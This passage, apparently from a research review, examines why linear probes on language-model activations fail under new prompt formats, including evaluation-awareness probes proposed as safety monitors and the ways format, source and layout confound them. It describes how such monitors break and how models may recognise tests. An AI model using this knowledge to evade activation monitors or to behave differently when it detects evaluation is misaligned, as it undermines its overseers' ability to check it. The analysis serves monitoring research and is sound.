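# When a Probe Fails Under a New Prompt Format: Probe Overfitting or a Change in the Model's Representation

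## Prompt formats, probes and the explanations of a failed probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers use probes to study what models represent, and some hope to use them as monitors that flag false answers without relying on the model's own assessment. Both uses depend on the probe still working when the same content appears in a different prompt format, but it often fails.

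Suppose a probe for truth is trained on sentences about cities in a bare format, where the prompt contains only the sentence. The probe scores "The city of Paris is in France." as true in this format, but as false in a question format that puts "Is the following correct?" before the sentence and "Answer:" after it. The probe may have learned how bare sentences look instead of whether they are true, in which case the remedy is a better probe. Or the model may encode truth differently when a question surrounds the sentence. Then even an excellent probe of bare sentences would fail, and any claim that the model has a single representation of truth would need qualifying.

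*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compares these two formats in Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the model studied most closely, probes trained on bare sentences about cities performed much worse in the question format at some layers but still performed well at others.

### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In most work on probes, activations come from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

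To train a probe, the researcher picks a layer and a token position. The position is usually the last token of the prompt, because in these models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last one can gather information from all of them. The model processes each labelled example once, and the researcher records the activation *h* at the chosen spot. For city sentences Poulis and colleagues had 1,594 examples, half true and half false. They trained on 1,116 and kept 478 for testing. They subtracted the average training activation *μ* from each *h*, then fitted a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each number in the activation, so that the score

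*s* = *w* · (*h* − *μ*)

tends to come out positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score into a probability. The threshold sits at *s* = 0, where that probability is one half. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each activation lies.

When a probe has 4,096 weights and 1,116 training examples, some direction will separate the examples under almost any assignment of labels, including a random one. A perfect score on the training data therefore means very little, so researchers report results on held-out examples. But held-out examples in the same format can't reveal that a probe relies on a pattern that works only in that format.

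Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly drawn positive example a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*). Three true and three false sentences form nine true–false pairs, so if the probe ranks eight of them correctly, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5 the ranking is inverted, and an AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the sign reversed. Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 when they tested probes trained on sentences like the one about Paris on negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). This example illustrates an inverted ranking, though negation changes a sentence's content and not just its format.

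AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold, so a probe can keep an AUROC of 1.0 while classifying every example as true.

Two scores recur in this literature. The own-format score comes from testing a probe in the format it was trained in, and the transferred score comes from testing it in another format without retraining. "The probe failed in the new format" nearly always means that the transferred score is low.

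### Models' own answers also vary with format

Prompt format here means the aspects of a prompt's presentation that can vary without changing its content, including separators, casing, spacing, field names, the template around the text and the layout of the answers. The question format above is a borderline case because it also adds a request. There is evidence from both model outputs and probes that purely cosmetic changes matter too.

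*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measures how sensitive models are to prompt format using FormatSpread, a tool that generates equivalent formats from a small grammar. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Rules join fields with a spacing string such as a line break, change the casing of descriptors, and number list items with letters or Roman numerals in various brackets. Two formats are equivalent if they use the same rules and descriptors and differ only in separators, spacing, casing and numbering. The grammar also excludes some unnatural combinations, such as line breaks inside fields that are joined on one line.

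The FormatSpread paper tested several models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten sampled formats per task and one or five worked examples in the prompt. The spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst, had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. These figures are lower bounds, because testing more formats can only widen the gap. FormatSpread can also search 320 formats, which are too many to test in full. It treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem and uses a fixed number of test runs, mostly on the formats that look best and then on those that look worst. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5.

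Some single edits had large effects. In a task with four possible answers, replacing the colon after each field name with a space raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would have scored about 25% if the four answers were about equally common, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards wrong answers rather than just confusing it. Sclar and colleagues scored this task by which valid answer the model ranked highest, so garbled output cannot explain the gap. They also found no general rule for choosing a good format, and a format that suited one model often did not suit another.

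In the same paper, a classifier was trained to identify which of ten formats a prompt used from LLaMA-2-7B's last-layer activation at the end of the prompt, compressed to 100 numbers. It was right at least 98% of the time on each of the 31 tasks analysed. The activations therefore contain strong information about format, which any probe can pick up by accident. This result does not establish whether format also disturbs the encoding of anything else.

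Benchmark prompts commonly show the model a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 non-alphanumeric characters. Accuracy (in percent) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, was as follows.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Mean over separators | Spread |
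|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.99 (line break) | 33.68 (&) | 39.83 | 18.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.02 (!) | 41.53 (#) | 49.73 | 23.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.16 (!) | 30.79 (?) | 43.36 | 29.37 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.23 (!) | 64.18 (closing bracket) | 73.66 | 16.05 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59 (@) | 32.97 (?) | 69.30 | 45.63 |

Changing the separator could put any of the compared models at the top of the ranking. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the separator. On a commonsense benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a spread of 40 points, against 29 for the 8-billion one. There is reason to read the largest spreads with some care, since a spread is the distance between two extremes. GPT-4o's result with the question mark is about four standard deviations below its mean, so that one character accounts for much of its 45-point spread. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science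 questions, the spreads were only 1.8 to 10.5 points. Naming the separator in the prompt also raised average accuracy, in one case from 29.9% to 57.8%, which suggests that much of the loss came from the model failing to parse the prompt and not from missing knowledge.

Su and colleagues traced the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In their toy task, the model has to find a key in a list of key–value pairs and return the value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Compared with a space, a line break raised the attention score of the correct key by 25% relative to the other keys. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one synthetic task. It shows that attention and accuracy change together, and they did not repair the attention pattern to see whether accuracy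 recovered.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that repair on typing errors by copying the attention pattern from a model's clean run into its run on misspelled text. Accuracy fell further in all four models, though for Mistral the fall was within the margin of error. Restoring the attention and the token content together recovered between 45% and 71% of the loss in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. It brought no reliable gain in the Qwen model, which had lost the least to begin with. The results for Llama, Mistral and Gemma suggest that attention and token content are hard to repair separately. This may not hold for changes of separator, because typing errors break words into unusual tokens and are not strictly a change of format.

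### What newer models show

Newer models remain sensitive to the surface of a prompt, but formatting alone seems to affect the strongest ones much less. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) padded the beginning and end of prompts with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.6 points, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 and GPT-5 lost 0.8. Edits within and between words, such as typos, split words and extra spaces, still lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. A single surface change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when one word in ten had a keyboard error. With its reasoning mode on, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%.

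Smaller comparisons suggest the same. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which more capable models were less sensitive to format, though still affected by it. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored a family of models that generate text by diffusion on a coding benchmark, using a different marker around the code. Scores changed modestly overall and more for small models, with one half-billion-parameter model gaining 6.2 points.

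*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks with five families of prompt wrapper, producing 140,000 outputs. The models differed sharply in their sensitivity to format, and a good part of the accuracy differences depended on whether the scoring script could parse the answer. A model can reach the same answer in two formats and be marked wrong in one because it wrote the answer in an unexpected form. Distinguishing these parsing failures from changed answers is crucial for studying probes, since only a changed answer gives a reason to expect the activations behind it to differ in content.

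### Five ways for a probe to fail

For a given format, let *d* be the average activation of the true examples minus the average activation of the false ones. This is the simplest version of what the literature calls a concept direction. A frozen probe separates true from false examples in that format when *w* · *d* is large compared with the spread of scores within each group. A new format can break this separation in several ways.

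The probe may have relied on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicted the label in the training data but isn't the concept. For example, in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe to tell test prompts from ordinary user requests. It labelled 94.5% of the user requests as tests after she had them rewritten in a benchmark's layout. Layout can be a shortcut only if it differs between the two classes in the training data. If all the training examples share a layout, as the bare city sentences do, a shortcut has to be another surface feature that varies among them, such as word frequency.

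An *offset* means that the new format adds roughly the same vector *c* to every activation. Every score then shifts by the same amount, *w* · *c*, which leaves the order of the scores and the AUROC unchanged but makes the old threshold incorrect. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports this pattern for a change of topic instead of format. The probe's average AUROC barely fell from one domain to another (0.952 to 0.943), but in the worst cases a threshold set to give 5% false alarms in one domain gave 26% or more in another.

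In a *rotation*, the model still separates true from false in the new format, but along a different direction, so *d* keeps its length and *w* · *d* shrinks towards zero. Poulis and colleagues found that, for simple facts, a probe trained in the bare format and one trained in the question format had almost orthogonal weight vectors.

*Weakening* makes the concept harder to read in the new format for any probe of the given kind, whatever its direction. Three-step arithmetic in the same experiments may be an example, since even a probe trained and tested in the question format reached an AUROC of only 0.59.

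Finally, the failure may come from a *changed judgment* by the model. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, records a case in which a doubled space in a science question turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. If a probe tracks what the model takes to be true, and the model now takes a true sentence to be false, the probe is working properly and counts as a failure only because the researcher scores it against the facts. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens. When Tran swapped easily confused words, the net change was near zero on every model, although around fifty individual answers changed on each.

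### Why a low transferred score does not settle it

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Editing the prompt changes the token sequence, which can change all 4,096 numbers of the activation, including their average position, the direction that separates true from false, and the scatter around it. In the same model, the question format gave a near-orthogonal direction for simple facts and a barely readable signal for one kind of arithmetic. A probe's weight vector also usually combines a part that tracks the concept with a part that tracks surface features correlated with the label. A new format can make the second part useless and also rotate the concept's direction away from the first.

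The transferred score alone does not show why a probe failed. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and a probe reads the horizontal one because true examples sat at +1 and false ones at −1 in the training format. If the probe's AUROC in a new format is 0.5, any of four explanations could account for it. The model may now put true and false at +1 and −1 on the vertical axis, which is a rotation. It may have lost the distinction on both axes, which is a weakening. The horizontal coordinate may have tracked some quirk of the training sentences that the new format scrambles, or the model's own verdicts may have become unrelated to the facts.

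AUROC helps distinguish an offset from other causes of a probe's failure. If accuracy drops but AUROC within the new format holds, an offset is the natural explanation. If AUROC within the format falls, an offset alone cannot be the cause. On a test set that mixes formats, however, offsets alone can lower AUROC, because false examples from a format with a high offset can outscore true ones from a format with a low offset. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for risky prompts had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on their original contrast and, without retraining, 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs. Resetting the threshold with labels from the matched pairs left a substantial error, so an offset cannot explain the whole loss. The paper describes its diagnostic as agnostic about the cause of the rest.

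A probe score below 0.5 on new data does not by itself show that the model has dropped the concept or reversed it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a probe for one type of lying in Llama-3.3-70B that scored above 0.95 on its own data and about 0.28 on a different set of true and false statements. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so there was a shared direction that the narrow probe had missed. The datasets differ in much more than format, but inferring a missing representation from a low score under a new format could be wrong for the same reason.

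Before choosing among the five explanations, a researcher has to make sure that only the format changed. Mishra and colleagues point out that transfer tests between datasets change the writing style, the topics, the source of the wrong answers and the difficulty all at once. When they varied these separately for medical questions, their probes' AUROC fell by about 0.10 when the writing style changed and by 0.21 when the exam dataset changed. They also rewrote the new dataset's questions in the style of the training exam and found that style did not explain the 0.21 loss. A change of format can also change which token the probe reads, because the bare sentence ends in a full stop and the question format ends in a colon. Poulis and colleagues checked whether this mattered by replacing the colon with a full stop, and their result held in the layers where the truth signal emerges.

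*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies models instructed to deceive, recommends applying one frozen probe across all conditions and reporting its results beside those of probes refitted in each condition before interpreting the difference as a change in the model's representation.

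## The view that the probe learned the format

On this view, a probe fails in a new format because it learned the format of its training prompts instead of the concept. A probe is trained only on activations and labels, so if every positive example has one layout and every negative example has another, training does not favour the concept over the layout.

Suppose the concept moves an activation by 1 along one axis, and a certain layout moves it by 3 along a perpendicular axis. In the training data the concept and the layout always occur together, so the average positive example is at (1, 3) and the average negative one is at (0, 0). A simple probe uses the difference between these averages as its weight vector, *w* = (1, 3). The average positive example then scores 1×1 + 3×3 = 10 and the average negative one scores 0, so the threshold halfway between them is 5. The probe classifies an example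 with the layout but not the concept as positive, because it scores 9, and an example with the concept but not the layout as negative, because it scores 1.

The weight vector in this example includes the concept's direction. Among examples with the layout, those with the concept score 10 and those without it score 9. Among examples without the layout, the corresponding scores are 1 and 0. If scores vary little around these values, the AUROC within each group stays high while the threshold classifies almost every example by layout. So classification rates alone can't show whether a probe responds only to the layout, or also responds to the concept and fails because of an offset.

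### Devbunova's four kinds of prompt

The best-known test of this view concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Safety tests would be unreliable if a model behaved differently during them, so several groups have looked for signs of evaluation awareness in activations. They usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which differ in both purpose and layout.

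Devbunova collected prompts for all four combinations of context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) and format (benchmark or conversational). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format are questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (school maths problems). The deployment prompts in conversational format are the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats. The evaluation prompts in conversational format are the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogues. For the deployment prompts in benchmark format, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) sorted the ShareGPT requests by the kind of task they resembled and rewrote the suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

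Length was another possible explanation, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median raw request only 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of raw requests from each bin, leaving 1,076 of each. She matched only these two cells for length. The rewritten requests are slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines are shorter.

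The probes are logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the last token of the prompt. The first probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, as in earlier work. The second, a pooled probe, was trained on all four cells, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

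| Kind of prompt | Source | Probe trained on two cells | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, conversational format | MuTual first turns | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, conversational format | ShareGPT first turns | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

For the two-cell probe, only the MuTual and rewritten rows carry much information, because it was trained on the other two cells. Its errors follow the layout almost perfectly in both directions, as the toy example predicts. The pattern barely changes with depth. At the five layers she reports, from 8 to 31, the probe classified between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten requests as evaluation.

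Two further checks suggest that the probe responds to layout rather than tone. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in a formal academic style but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had also accidentally included an answer, which hid part of the layout effect. After Devbunova removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

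This is strong evidence that a probe trained in the usual way sorts these prompts mainly by layout. The probe could still contain some information about context, because Devbunova reports classification rates at a fixed threshold and gives no AUROC for benchmark questions against rewritten requests. A probe like the one in the toy example, with a small but real concept component, would produce much the same table.

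### What the pooled probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the pooled probe learned context once format stopped predicting the label. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, also describe her pooled design as recovering a genuine context signal. The pooled probe scored well, but she tested it on a held-out fifth of the same four cells, and each cell has its own origin.

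Let *f* be 1 for prompts in benchmark format, *m* be 1 for MuTual lines and *r* be 1 for prompts that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote, with each of them 0 otherwise. Consider the score

*s* = *f* + *m* − *r* − ½.

Benchmark questions and MuTual lines score +½. Ordinary requests and rewritten requests score −½, the latter because the −1 for the rewriting cancels the +1 for the format. This probe classifies all four cells without error, though none of its features is about context. It needs only three features, all about where a prompt came from or how it looks, and a model's activations plausibly contain all three. Testing on a held-out fifth of the same cells can't reveal that the probe ignores context, because those prompts have the same origins.

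If four clusters of activations are tight enough and their centres don't lie in one plane, a linear probe can separate them into any two groups. Four centres can easily meet this condition in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A useful control would be to give the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests one label and the MuTual lines and rewritten requests the other, a grouping that matches no sensible concept of evaluation. If a probe learned this grouping just as easily, the pooled probe's high score would be very weak evidence that it had learned context. Devbunova does not report such a control.

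The perfect score on MuTual is especially suspect. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue and calls the result an approximation of a conversational evaluation. Without the remaining turns and the task, it's hard to see how the model could recognise the line as part of a test. A probe could more easily recognise the style of MuTual's dialogues, or their shortness, since she did not match that cell for length.

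Devbunova tested both probes outside the four cells, on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. Both probes classified all 920 prompts as deployment, although all of them come from evaluations. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result also fits the suspicion that the pooled probe recognises its sources, since such a probe would not be expected to generalise to new benchmarks. But the evidence is ambiguous, because the model may represent a bare harmful request as something a real user would send.

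That ambiguity affects the labels too. A request rewritten with four lettered options counts as deployment only because of its history, which the model can't see. From the text alone, "this is a test" is a reasonable guess, since ordinary users rarely send multiple-choice questions. Nayan and colleagues gave the same 5,733 four-cell prompts to open models and asked them to judge whether each was an evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, had an AUROC of 0.491, against 0.644 on a standard set of chat transcripts. It classified over 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, but almost none of the rewritten requests. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct showed the same pattern, and the best of the models reached only 0.622.

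The two-cell probe therefore makes the same mistake the model makes when asked directly. If the model treats benchmark layout as a sign of a test, a probe that tracks the model's own classification should also follow the layout, and Devbunova's 94.5% would partly reflect that classification. This possibility is specific to concepts like evaluation, for which layout is real evidence. Layout has no bearing on whether Paris is in France, so for truth the same behaviour would be an error.

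One could test what the pooled probe learned by holding out whole sources. For instance, one could train it on all four cells, with MuTual as the conversational evaluation, then test it on conversational evaluation prompts from a dataset not used in training. Even if the probe succeeded, further tests of pooled probes would be needed to determine whether all the formats share one direction or the probe combines several.

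### The same confound in the test data

Removing the layout difference from the training data isn't enough if it remains in the test data. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that tell the model it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the last token's activation across the pairs. The two prompts in each pair have the same layout, so the direction cannot have picked up benchmark layout as a shortcut during training.

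They then scored real prompts by projecting their activations onto this direction. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. Random directions, used as a control, did not reproduce this result, which is some evidence against the view that such probes detect only layout. But the test set had 100 user requests from WildChat, another collection of chats, and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The two sets differ in source, topic and style, so a direction that correlates with any of these differences will separate them. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, which would be surprising if the direction represented a single concept.

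Test data alone can inflate such scores. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the 400 prompts on which several published evaluation-awareness scores rest. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier given only which words occurred in a prompt, with no access to any language model, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to evaluation, and words such as "write" and "message" to deployment. Noël grouped repeated texts so that none appeared in both training and test data. With randomly permuted labels, the same classifier scored 0.515.

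That classifier had access to the labels, so its score isn't directly comparable to that of a direction built from other prompts. Noël therefore also built directions that could not contain information about evaluation. A direction published by Manek averages the activation differences over 204 pairs of prompts. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging, which destroys the distinction between the two classes but keeps the rest of the procedure the same. Across four models and two ways of rendering the prompt, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The scores can be so high partly because the published measure takes the best of many layers and counts an AUROC below 0.5 as equal to one the same distance above it, so even a meaningless direction will do well on one of the layers.

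The choice of training prompts also affects the results. Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it was being evaluated and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's score and its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies disagree about whether larger models score higher, and both results fall within this range.

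The directions also differed between phrasings. Two directions built from the same pair of phrasings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different phrasings had a cosine similarity of 0.37. In Noël's breakdown, 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all phrasings, and most of the rest was specific to a particular evaluation or deployment phrase. Averaging over phrasings reduces this phrase-specific variance, but adding more task texts doesn't. Under fairly generous assumptions, Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine phrasings, whereas current studies use one.

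These results are strong evidence against treating a single probe's score as a property of the model. They don't show that models lack a representation of being tested, and Noël explicitly limits the claim to the method of measurement. The 68-degree angle is also compatible with the rival view that representations change with format, since the direction could vary with the phrasing because the model encodes evaluation somewhat differently under each phrase.

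### Regressing format out

A researcher who can't collect better data may try to remove the format from the activations statistically. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions on deduction (applying rules) from LogiQA 2.0, 250 on induction (generalising from cases) from ARC-Challenge and 250 on abduction (finding the best explanation) from αNLI, and labelled each question by its benchmark.

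In cross-validation, a linear probe on the last prompt token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A second probe, trained to identify the benchmark, also reached 100%. This was inevitable because the two sets of labels differ only in name.

Sahoo and colleagues then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients) to predict each activation from the benchmark used, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the format accounts for the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

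That conclusion doesn't follow, because the procedure would have produced chance accuracy whatever the model represented. A regression on benchmark identity predicts roughly the average activation for each benchmark. Subtracting that prediction leaves all three benchmarks with an average of zero. Each benchmark tests a different kind of reasoning, so the three kinds of reasoning also end up with the same average.

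*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class's average activation. For a convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality). So a probe does no better on the real examples than it would if each one were replaced by its class average. If those averages are all equal, the probe would then receive the same input for every example, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

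If one of the 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-14B's activation were a perfect marker of deduction, equal to 1 for every deductive question and 0 for every other, the regression would predict it almost exactly and subtract the prediction, and the new probe could not detect deduction. The regression would also remove the truth signal from a dataset in which all the true sentences came from one source and all the false ones from another. The ridge penalty leaves a small part of each average in the activations, evidently too little for the probe to use.

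Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations. They note that regressing out benchmark identity may remove genuine signal along with the format, and they suggest that future work remove only the number of options and the response length. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because their claim about format rests mainly on the regression that includes benchmark identity.

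Regression is more informative when the format and the label overlap only partly. Write *y* for the label and *ℓ* for the layout, each 0 or 1 and each value equally common, and suppose they agree in a share *p* of the examples. Let the concept contribute a vector *a* to the activation and the layout a vector *b*, so that an activation is *y*·*a* + *ℓ*·*b* plus noise. A regression on layout alone gives it the coefficient *b* + (2*p* − 1)·*a*, because layout partly predicts the label and so takes credit for some of the concept. Subtracting this removes all of the layout's effect. It also shrinks the gap between the two classes along *a*, to a fraction

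1 − (2*p* − 1)²

of its original size. If layout and label agree half of the time, the whole gap survives. With 75% agreement 75% of it survives, with 90% only 36%, and with complete agreement nothing.

A better method is to include both the label and the layout in the regression and subtract only the layout's contribution. This preserves the concept, but it works only if label and layout sometimes disagree, as in deployment prompts written in benchmark format. If they always agree, the two regression columns are identical and no statistical method can separate their effects. The missing cases then have to come from new data, and Devbunova's rewritten requests were an attempt to supply them.

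Even a chance result after such a regression is weaker evidence than it seems. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), another paper on concept erasure, notes that a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC when the class averages are equal. Suppose all true sentences score 0, while 90% of the false ones score +1 and the remaining 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but a false sentence outscores a true one nine times out of ten.

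Sahoo and colleagues' other checks are stronger evidence than the regression, but weaker than they appear. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, a probe still distinguished them almost perfectly, so the number of options wasn't the main cue. The paper also reports that a classifier using only the number of options reached 33.3% accuracy. It describes this as partial separation, but 33.3% is exactly chance for three benchmarks. A classifier that made full use of the number of options would reach about 67%, because only αNLI has two.

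All 750 questions also used the same prompt template, so the classes had the same separators, casing and instruction wording, which is what "format" usually means in studies of prompt sensitivity. They differed in vocabulary, subject, passage length and number of options. The experiment is therefore a clear example of a training set in which source and label coincide, but it provides little evidence about what happens to a probe when only the format changes.

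Two of their experiments didn't use the regression. One compared the model's activations on its own written reasoning with its activations on short descriptions of deduction, induction and abduction. The closest description matched the intended kind of reasoning in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. They take this to mean that the model reasons in largely the same way on all three benchmarks. But with several hundred answers, a gap of nine points is about five standard errors, so there is some difference between the benchmarks. It could come from their subject matter, and similarity to three handwritten descriptions is a crude way to classify reasoning.

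In the other experiment they steered the model by adding the vector from the average activation of one kind of reasoning to that of another, then checked whether it correctly answered questions it had previously got wrong. The steering vector corrected 40.0% of these answers, while 20 random vectors of equal length corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well, which gives *p* = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

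The steering test would probably have missed a modest real effect. It used at most 15 questions, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, and with all 15, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is a little more than one question. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so the steering vector would have had to beat all 20 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The vector also mixes whatever the model represents about reasoning with every other difference between the benchmarks, so it could fail to steer the model even if a purer direction would succeed.

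### Evidence from probes that move between models

Devbunova and Sahoo et al. both studied data in which source and label are entangled. Some probes also lose accuracy in a new format when nothing about the layout could have given away the label. The most suggestive evidence on these probes comes from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, in which Bakker and Louizos (2026) mainly asked whether a probe trained on one model can work on another. Two models' activations aren't directly comparable, because the numbers have different meanings and one model sometimes has more of them. Bakker and Louizos get around this with a fixed set of 300 example prompts, called anchors, that every model processes. They describe each new prompt by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. This gives a list of 300 numbers in which each position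 means the same thing in every model, so a probe trained on such lists from one model can run unchanged on another.

Their prompt test used three question sets (TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU), each with two and with four answer options, and the probes predicted which option was correct. The position of the correct option was random, and all training prompts had the same layout, so the probes could not use layout as a shortcut. They trained all the probes on the usual prompt, which begins with an instruction to answer with only a letter. They then tested the probes on prompts without that instruction, which contained only the question and its options.

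On average over the six datasets, probes trained and tested on the same model lost 0.111 AUROC if they were ordinary and 0.081 if they were anchored. For anchored probes transferred from another model, AUROC changed by only 0.011. The gap was wider for recall, the share of positive examples a probe detects when 10% false alarms are allowed. Ordinary probes lost 23.7 percentage points of recall, while transferred ones changed by 1.4.

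Under the usual prompt, the transferred probes, which had never been trained on the model in question, were 0.041 worse than the same-model anchored probes. Their performance changed so little under the shortened prompt that they must have been ahead there by about 0.03 or more.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that the strongest same-model probes may rely on features that predict the answer well for one model and one style of prompt, but not for a new model or a new prompt. A probe that works across models can't depend much on such features, so changing the prompt should reduce its accuracy less. They call this interpretation tentative, because results from one family of prompt changes don't establish that transferred probes generally select more robust features.

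The design supports part of this view. A transferred probe and a same-model anchored probe read the same 300 numbers from the same model. If the shorter prompt had erased the information about the correct answer, or moved all of it to new directions, both probes would have lost accuracy. The transferred probe held up, so much of that information must have stayed where it was, and the same-model probe lost accuracy because of the additional things it had learned to read. A transferred probe could also hold up because it was already near chance and had little accuracy to lose, as was the case for Llama-3.2-3B on two-option TruthfulQA. But the transferred AUROC was above 0.94 on both versions of SciQ and MMLU, so this can't explain much of the difference.

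It is less clear what the brittle features are. They could be accidental quirks of a few hundred training questions, as we would expect if the probe had learned the format. They could also be part of how that particular model represents the correct answer when told to reply with a letter, a real encoding that the model stops using when that instruction is removed. Either would help a same-model probe under the usual prompt and hurt it under the shorter one.

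## The view that the model's representation changes with the format

On this view, a probe can fail in a new format because the model represents the content differently there. The model may encode truth along a different direction, or it may encode truth less clearly. Poulis and colleagues' probes for bare sentences and for questions are nearly orthogonal, which suggests a change of direction. In either case, removing shortcuts from the probe's training data would not help, because examples in the old format contain no information about how the model encodes truth in the new one.

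Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the case most directly in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Most earlier studies trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. Haller and colleagues accept that such tests show how useful a probe is in practice, but argue that they provide no evidence of how generally a model can apply its knowledge. They instead alter the statements, train a new probe on some of the altered statements and test it on others. If this probe separates true from false poorly, they take that as evidence that the model's representation is fragile.

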